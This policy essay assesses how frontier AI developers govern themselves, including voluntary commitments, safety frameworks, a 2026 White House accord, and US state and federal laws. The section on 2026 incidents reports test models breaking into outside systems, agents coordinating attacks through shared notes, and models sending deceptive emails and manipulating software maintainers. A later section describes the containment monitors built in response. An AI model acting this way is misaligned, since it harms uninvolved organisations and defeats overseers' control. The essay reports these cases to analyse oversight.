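| Airlines and aircraft makers | Strong | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes, though crashes kill many |
| Nuclear operators | Strong | To each other | Yes | Strong | Mostly |
| Chemical makers | Strong after Bhopal | Accidents more than pollution | No | Moderate | Mostly |
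| Derivatives dealers | Weak | No | Yes | Weak | No |
| Frontier AI developers | Unclear | Some | Yes | Uncertain | Only for ordinary harms |

Having few members does not help self-regulation much by itself, since a handful of banks dominated derivatives trading. The threat of state action seems to matter more. King and Lenox cite Rees's view that INPO worked partly because the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and they suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. Competition law increases this need because it often stops trade associations from punishing their own members.

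This weakens the case for having Congress rule out stricter regulation of AI and rely on private rules. The American government showed that it can act quickly against a developer when it imposed unexplained export controls on Anthropic's models, but the threat of such action encourages good behaviour only if companies know what would trigger it.

Researchers could use Barnett and King's method to test whether publicly traded AI developers share a reputation. If an accident at one company lowers its rivals' share prices, the rivals have a reason to police it. If their prices rise because investors expect them to win its customers, an AI version of INPO would probably struggle. Even a successful one would cover only its members, and foreign developers or makers of open-weight models could decline to join.

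### Whether the cases fit too neatly

Anyone can support a theory of regulation by choosing industries that fit it, but these five include difficult cases for both sides. Advocates of strict rules have to explain the internet, which created enormous value under light regulation, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which failed under a dedicated regulator. Defenders of markets have to explain AIG and Responsible Care's failure to reduce pollution.

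Some of the evidence also counts against the five conditions. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents even though it had more than 100 members and punished none of them. Boeing met all the conditions better than most companies, and the 737 MAX still crashed twice. The conditions therefore make success more likely but do not guarantee it.

Offshore oil companies also knew that they shared a reputation. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, an Amoco executive complained that the public had painted his company "with the same brush" as Exxon. But according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the industry's trade association spent years resisting a rule that would have made every company show it had a complete system for managing safety. The American government made this compulsory only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, almost two decades after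 the United Kingdom had adopted the same approach. Many of the same companies were already working under the British rules in the North Sea. Without a credible threat from the state, a shared reputation had led the industry to fight the rule instead of policing its members.

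## How AI developers have governed themselves

Since 2023, frontier developers have made *voluntary commitments*, public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. Their conduct after making these promises is a fairly direct test of how well companies can govern themselves.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, guard the models' weights against theft, reward people who report weaknesses, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

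*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored the 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the items. OpenAI met 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%.

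Companies did well on promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 published what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The average for labelling AI-made images and audio was 92%, but half of the companies passed automatically because they had no models that produce such material.

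A zero means that a company published no evidence, so it may have guarded its weights well without disclosing how. However, at least one company met each item on weight security, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without helping thieves.

The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the companies, so nobody recorded what they were doing before they signed.

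### Company safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company will handle severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks rely on *if-then commitments*. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then the developer will tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

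Some developers have acted on these commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds, and added safeguards as a precaution. This is the best evidence that the frameworks affect what companies do, since safeguards cost money and block some honest customers. But each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. Unlike aviation and nuclear rules, the frameworks rarely give a number for how much risk is acceptable, and there is no standard outside audit of whether a company has followed its own framework.

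The frameworks also leave developers room to retreat if their rivals are less careful:

| Framework | Response to dangerous capabilities | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Add safeguards at the "High" level, and halt development at "Critical" until safeguards are strong enough | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Meet a stricter standard for security and release at each level | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would admit the risk and press the US government to regulate |
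| Google, version 3 (2025) | Add security and other safeguards when a model reaches a critical capability level | Google presents some safeguards as advice to the whole industry, since they do little good if only one company adopts them |

OpenAI's clause allowed it to relax a safeguard only if it confirmed that the danger had really changed, announced the decision, judged that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the promise to unilaterally hold back a model if its safeguards were not ready. That version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought every developer should do.

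There is a sensible argument for clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. If a criminal can already use a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent little harm and mostly send customers to the rival. But suppose three developers block 99%, 98% and 90% of attempts at misuse. If the first two may relax their safeguards to just above the third's level, all three could end up near 90%, and the third would lose its main reason to improve. The third developer, which sets the level for the others, may never have published a safety framework.

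A clause of this kind could also discourage a rival from cutting corners, because the rival would gain little if others did the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's account, developers that pace themselves restrain each other in this way. But this restraint works only if each company can see how careful the others are, and their most important safeguards are largely hidden.

### Reviews by agreement with the government

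In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give the US government early access to their most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements under the Biden administration. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess the models for risks such as cyberattacks, but officials were not blocking releases. This change is modest but useful because it lets people outside the company test a model before the public gets it.

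A broader framework followed in August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the leading companies agreed to it at a White House meeting, and that the administration did not plan to publish it. Developers could voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covered closed models that had state-of-the-art abilities and posed a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under an order President Trump signed in June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and the tests behind that decision may be secret.

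Under one reported provision, the developer's own employees would have only limited access to the model during the review. This addresses a gap in most earlier proposals for governing AI, which focused on public release even though companies often use new models internally long before they sell them.

Smaller companies and makers of open-weight models complained that a few large firms had helped shape rules that nobody else could read. The framework apparently left out open-weight models. That spares their developers a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that they regard as approved by the government. A voluntary scheme could therefore protect established companies much as the licences Stigler described did. It would also not cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worried officials in Washington.

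Critics with very different aims objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies may read. Thierer, who wants far fewer rules, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He has a point, because the government had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models two months earlier, which gave developers good reason to fear the consequences of refusing a review. The companies' cooperation is therefore weak evidence that markets alone produce oversight.

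Governments can also push companies to be less careful. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military uses of its models. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and lawsuits followed. A developer that depends on government contracts might have given way.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

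1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** also assesses whether the controls work.
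4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and wrote that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in three ways. It covers training as well as release. It has an outsider check the company's controls, whereas the earlier promise concerned attacks on the model itself. It also sends the findings to directors who can overrule managers. Boeing's engineers, who felt pressure from managers while certifying the 737 MAX, could have benefited from a similar route to directors.

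But the Accord has no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. If an auditor discovered that a company's monitoring missed half of a model's attempts to escape from a test, the auditor would tell the board committee, which could act on the finding or ignore it. The company would not have to tell the public, and it could hire a different auditor the next year.

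Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and publicly verifiable. The Accord is fairly precise about who must check whom, but it lets each company decide what counts as "robust" controls. It suits most of its signatories, though it fits Nvidia less well because Nvidia mainly sells chips. It is weakest on verification, since outsiders could hardly tell a company that kept every promise from one that kept none. The Accord also lets each company set its own pace, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

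The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The incidents of 2026

The Accord's clause about hacking responded to events that summer, when AI models broke into other organisations' computers during their developers' tests.

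OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents came to use the notes as a kind of message board, where they shared partial attack methods and divided up the work.

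Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet, although their instructions described their surroundings as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into another company's systems after a contractor made a similar mistake.

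The UK government's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

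The organisations that the models broke into were in the same position as the hospital in earlier examples. They had no part in the tests and could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer supplier. Customer demand could not have done much either, because the break-ins began before the developers had sold anything.

The incidents are strong evidence that the companies' internal controls were inadequate. Within a few months of each other, several well-funded developers failed to keep models inside their tests, though all of them had published safety frameworks. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-in. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff had seen the danger, but the company lacked a way to make its leaders act on it.

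The disclosures are better evidence for self-governance. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic judged its models' behaviour in the four cases misaligned, meaning contrary to their developer's intentions. The company found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though they had not tried to hide what they did. A company that cared only about its image would probably have blamed the misconfiguration alone.

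Still, staying silent would have been risky, because a company that discovers a break-in can go public first, and a government institute had already caught Mythos 5 behaving similarly. The disclosures therefore show that developers will report an incident that someone else might reveal. They are much weaker evidence that developers would report an incident that stays inside their own network, where there is no victim to complain.

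### Pauses and a delay

After the incidents, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to install monitoring that is meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and ends the task. It also cut off most of its computing clusters' outgoing internet traffic, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Both companies asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents.

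These are real changes that no law required, but they came after the damage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

Many people at the companies thought that voluntary restraint would not be enough. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours.

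On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and more confidence in its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

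This decision is the strongest evidence for self-governance, because Anthropic gave up time that its rivals could use, and did so before anything had gone wrong with the model. The decision came nine months after the company dropped its promise to hold back models unilaterally. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It can accept such delays more easily than many companies, partly because its planned share structure gives outside investors almost no control.

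The delay nevertheless had a tiny effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7% of its length. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its rivals did not stop. The estimate comes from a forecasting model with many uncertain assumptions, but it would have to be many times too low for one company's delay to matter much to the industry's pace. The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents the theft of the model's weights, a benefit the estimate does not measure.

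Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities for 14 days after training it. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The total delay is still longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new model. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is nevertheless hopelessly inadequate and that developers need to stop.

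In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that restraint spreads between AI companies through a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

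This explanation is plausible because a few hundred researchers have great bargaining power in this industry. Their influence should be strongest on practices that job candidates can see and rivals can easily adopt, such as publishing a safety framework. It is less likely to persuade a rival to accept a six-week delay. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted similar pauses and monitoring tools in 2026, but they did so after similar incidents and could have reached these measures independently. Clearer evidence would be a rival copying the November delay without having had an incident of its own.

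### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can often see what auditors and officials cannot, so self-governance depends heavily on whether employees may speak about what they see. On 9 October 2026, ten days after the Accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

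The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI holds the evidence. A company with valuable secrets has to enforce rules about them, and a safety researcher could break those rules as easily as anyone else. But an evaluator such as METR depends on employees to explain what a model did and which records to ask for. If employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly to an evaluator, they will say less, whatever the true reason for these dismissals. That would weaken the Accord's third layer at every company where employees had this fear.

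Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to do this. These evaluators could look things up for themselves, but they would still need protection from the company, which could otherwise end the arrangement if it disliked their questions.

### Whether fear of law explains the good behaviour

If companies behave well mainly to avoid regulation, self-governance works only while regulation remains a threat. The timing of OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules, published on 2 June 2026, fits this explanation. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that it came one day after a White House order on advanced AI, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, and alongside a bipartisan draft law. The Accord also fits, because its signatories acknowledged that its four layers might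 become law, and a company that already has them will find such a law easy to obey.

Other facts fit this explanation badly. Companies kept publishing and updating safety frameworks in 2025, when the federal government was hostile to new rules. California and the European Union were writing rules that year, however. The Accord came from a president who had pushed back against calls for regulation, so a company that feared only federal law could have done less. Anthropic has asked for laws stricter than anything it has promised, including limits on how fast AI may improve AI. Such laws benefit a company that expects to be careful anyway, because they require its rivals to be careful too.

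The companies may also have a financial motive. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and that they seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Investors dislike uncontrolled hacking at least as much as legislators do. This motive could outlast a particular bill in Congress, but it encourages precautions that investors can see.

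Fear of law therefore probably explains some of the companies' behaviour, especially their readiness to accept audits and government testing. It explains the November delay poorly, since no pending bill required it. The motives would be easier to separate if Congress ruled out new duties for several years. Companies that still kept their outside evaluators and waiting periods would be acting for their own reasons, though outsiders could tell only if the companies published enough information.

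## What national laws now require of AI developers

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. Congress had debated several bills but passed none by early December 2026, so most of the law specific to American frontier developers comes from these three states.

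Legal duties differ in how much of the decision about a model they leave to its developer. The lightest only require the developer to publish what it does about severe risks, while the heaviest let the government stop a model or block its release. The table lists these duties from lightest to heaviest and includes the most detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (not passed) |
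|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit of compliance | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly |
| Outside review of whether safeguards are good enough | No | No | No | At least every six months, for the largest developers |
| Government can stop a model | No | No | No | In an emergency |
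| Government must approve a release | No | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

The last kind of duty has also had support in Congress. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring the sale of any advanced AI system until it met federal safety criteria. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy would have tested the systems. This would be a licensing requirement, which none of the three states has come close to adopting.

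### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after a bitter fight over its liability rules and its fixed threshold of computing power. The Carnegie Endowment found that later state bills shifted from liability towards transparency, partly in response to that controversy.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *SB 53* in September 2025. The law covers frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days,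 or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that cost a hospital $50 million would fall far below the damage threshold. The law therefore leaves ordinary misuse of AI to tort and criminal law.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. The break-ins that AI models carried out during tests in 2026 injured nobody, so the models' developers may not have had to report them. This gap is serious because incidents that do no lasting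 damage are the least harmful way to learn what can go wrong.

The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal officials, or to colleagues with the power to correct it. It probably would not protect someone who took the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. The dispute over the OpenAI dismissals was partly about this kind of disclosure.

A more basic limitation of SB 53 is that developers write the frameworks the state enforces, and may change them as long as they publish their reasons. SB 53 therefore would not prevent a change like Anthropic's in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to unilaterally hold back models. The law could also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could violate. But published frameworks let customers, journalists and rivals compare companies, and a conspicuously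 thin one would be embarrassing. AEI considers mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite much of it. Hochul thought the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's definitions closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

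New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in two ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules without new legislation. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that private citizens cannot sue under the act.

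Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework but won't assess the framework's quality. In the chemical industry, certification of this kind made no measurable difference to accidents. It may work better for AI if auditors can examine what a company's models did as well as its paperwork.

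New York's act originally had an audit requirement too. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the requirement was dropped during months of negotiation that the industry heavily influenced. The industry also lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part.

### Washington's attempts at a national rule

Much of the federal debate has been about *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to discourage those laws by executive order. The order, dated 11 December 2025, told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal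 Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the light-touch framework that ICLE welcomed, and asked Congress to turn it into law. The administration's priorities soon changed. Bullock dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking ability alarmed officials who had dismissed such risks for months. In June Trump signed the order that called for voluntary reviews of new models.

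That week Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. By the Cato Institute's count, it ran to more than 250 pages, and it covered transparency, cybersecurity, research and worker training. The draft would have blocked many state AI laws for three years, which is why Bullock judged it "net-negative." According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

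Obernolte introduced a more focused bill on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) quotes the bill's sponsors as wanting clear national rules that concentrate on the few largest developers. A month later, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee take up the bill in September.

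### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, divides developers by size but would require all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Unlike California's law, it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is hurt.

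A developer counts as *large* if, over three years, it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Such a developer would need a safety framework, a yearly audit and a quarterly summary of the dangers from models it uses internally. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the audit's result.

A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. Unlike the auditor, the verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model that offers $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected harm is $10 billion.

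That definition lets Congress set the principle, as Hadfield and Freedman would want. But the verifier would still have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and a small change in the estimate, to 6%, would make the same model fail. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Hadfield and Clark warned against this kind of protection, citing the credit-rating agencies that had it before 2008. The government could still revoke a lenient verifier's licence.

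The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would run as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
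3. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and may renew it if the danger continues.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The bill's process addresses much of the criticism of the export controls on Anthropic's models. The Secretary would have to explain a final order, publish it and notify Congress. The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

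Critics of government power would still have reason to worry. Courts could not normally review a provisional order, and six weeks is a long time in this industry. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", which gives the Secretary a lot of discretion. An official who wanted to avoid the safeguards could also give a different reason, such as foreign access to a model's technology.

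The power to stop a model goes beyond the spirit of light-touch regulation, though developers could still release models without asking permission. Someone who accepts general law for ordinary harms could reasonably support that power, because paying damages after a catastrophe would not remedy it.

### After the midterms

On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop a model. But *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger protections. On the same day, Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER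 Act that would also preserve stronger state laws.

Both proposals were still pending in early December. If Congress does not pass them before the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Democrats who will then be in charge also have other plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat's framework for catastrophic risks and a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers.

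Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A law that only cancelled state rules would probably fail in a Democratic Congress, and Trump might not sign a strict law that left every state free to add more. The obvious compromise is a fairly strong federal standard in exchange for limited preemption of state laws. If the two sides cannot agree, state laws will remain the main rules for frontier developers in 2027, which is a better result for supporters of regulation than for the White House.

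### Fifty laboratories or one rulebook

In 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic argument for leaving rules to the states when he wrote that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* applies the idea to AI and calls California the "test bed" for governing frontier models.

Comparing states to see which rules work is easier for some AI rules than for others. If one state requires hospitals to tell patients when AI reads their scans and another does not, researchers can compare the two. They cannot do the same for catastrophic risk, because every state gets the same models from the same companies. A safeguard that Illinois forces on a developer protects Texans too, so there is no state without the safeguard to use for comparison. States can still learn practical lessons from each other,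 such as whether auditors find problems.

California's SB 53 and similar laws in other states apply to developers that do business in the state, wherever their offices are. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still have to follow California's rules unless it also gave up its Californian customers. The older debate about competition between states fits frontier AI poorly, because it concerned corporate law, and a company can choose where to incorporate. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary argued that Delaware had attracted companies by writing lax corporate law, and that other states had followed it in a race to the bottom. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so states had reason to compete by writing good law.

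Another problem is that one state's rule can affect the whole country. Illinois has about 4% of the American population, so if an Illinois rule delayed a useful model everywhere, about 96% of the people affected would have no vote in Illinois. This is the best argument for preemption. But if the rule prevented a national disaster, about 96% of the people it protected would also live in other states, so Illinois could just as easily do too little. The argument therefore supports a national rule, but it supports a strict one as much as a weak one.

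The cost of complying with many rulebooks depends on whether they conflict. A developer can satisfy both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours. The three laws share most of their definitions, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that together they are "essentially a national framework". New York can accept a federal incident report in place of its own, according to Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois has barred its cities from regulating AI. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is therefore weak for these three, though it could become stronger if a dozen states each required their own auditors. It is already stronger for the hundreds of bills on other uses of AI.

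Congress has handled conflicts over earlier technologies in different ways. When California began to regulate car exhaust in the 1960s, Congress barred other states from writing their own standards but let California apply for permission to keep stricter ones. It later allowed other states to copy California's, so carmakers faced at most two sets of standards. California also passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, in 2002, and every other state had followed by 2018. Congress did not pass a general federal law, and companies coped with the state laws. In 2016, Congress replaced Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food with a milder national rule, a month after Vermont's law took effect.

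The exhaust compromise looks like the best model for AI. A federal standard plus one stricter alternative would keep most of the advantages of uniformity and leave some protection if the federal agency stopped enforcing its rules. The original FRONTIER Act is closer to the food case. It would indefinitely stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. States could still apply their general laws, including tort law, and protect children.

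It would also bar states from regulating some developers that its own duties would not cover. For example, a start-up that spent $5 billion on AI research but had no product to sell would not count as a large developer. It would not need a safety framework or an audit, and no state could require either. California's revenue threshold leaves the same gap, but the state legislature is free to close it.

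### Heavier rules abroad

The European Union's AI Act is stricter than any American law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 relies on public reports, while the European law directs similar disclosures to regulators. The European Commission can examine a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

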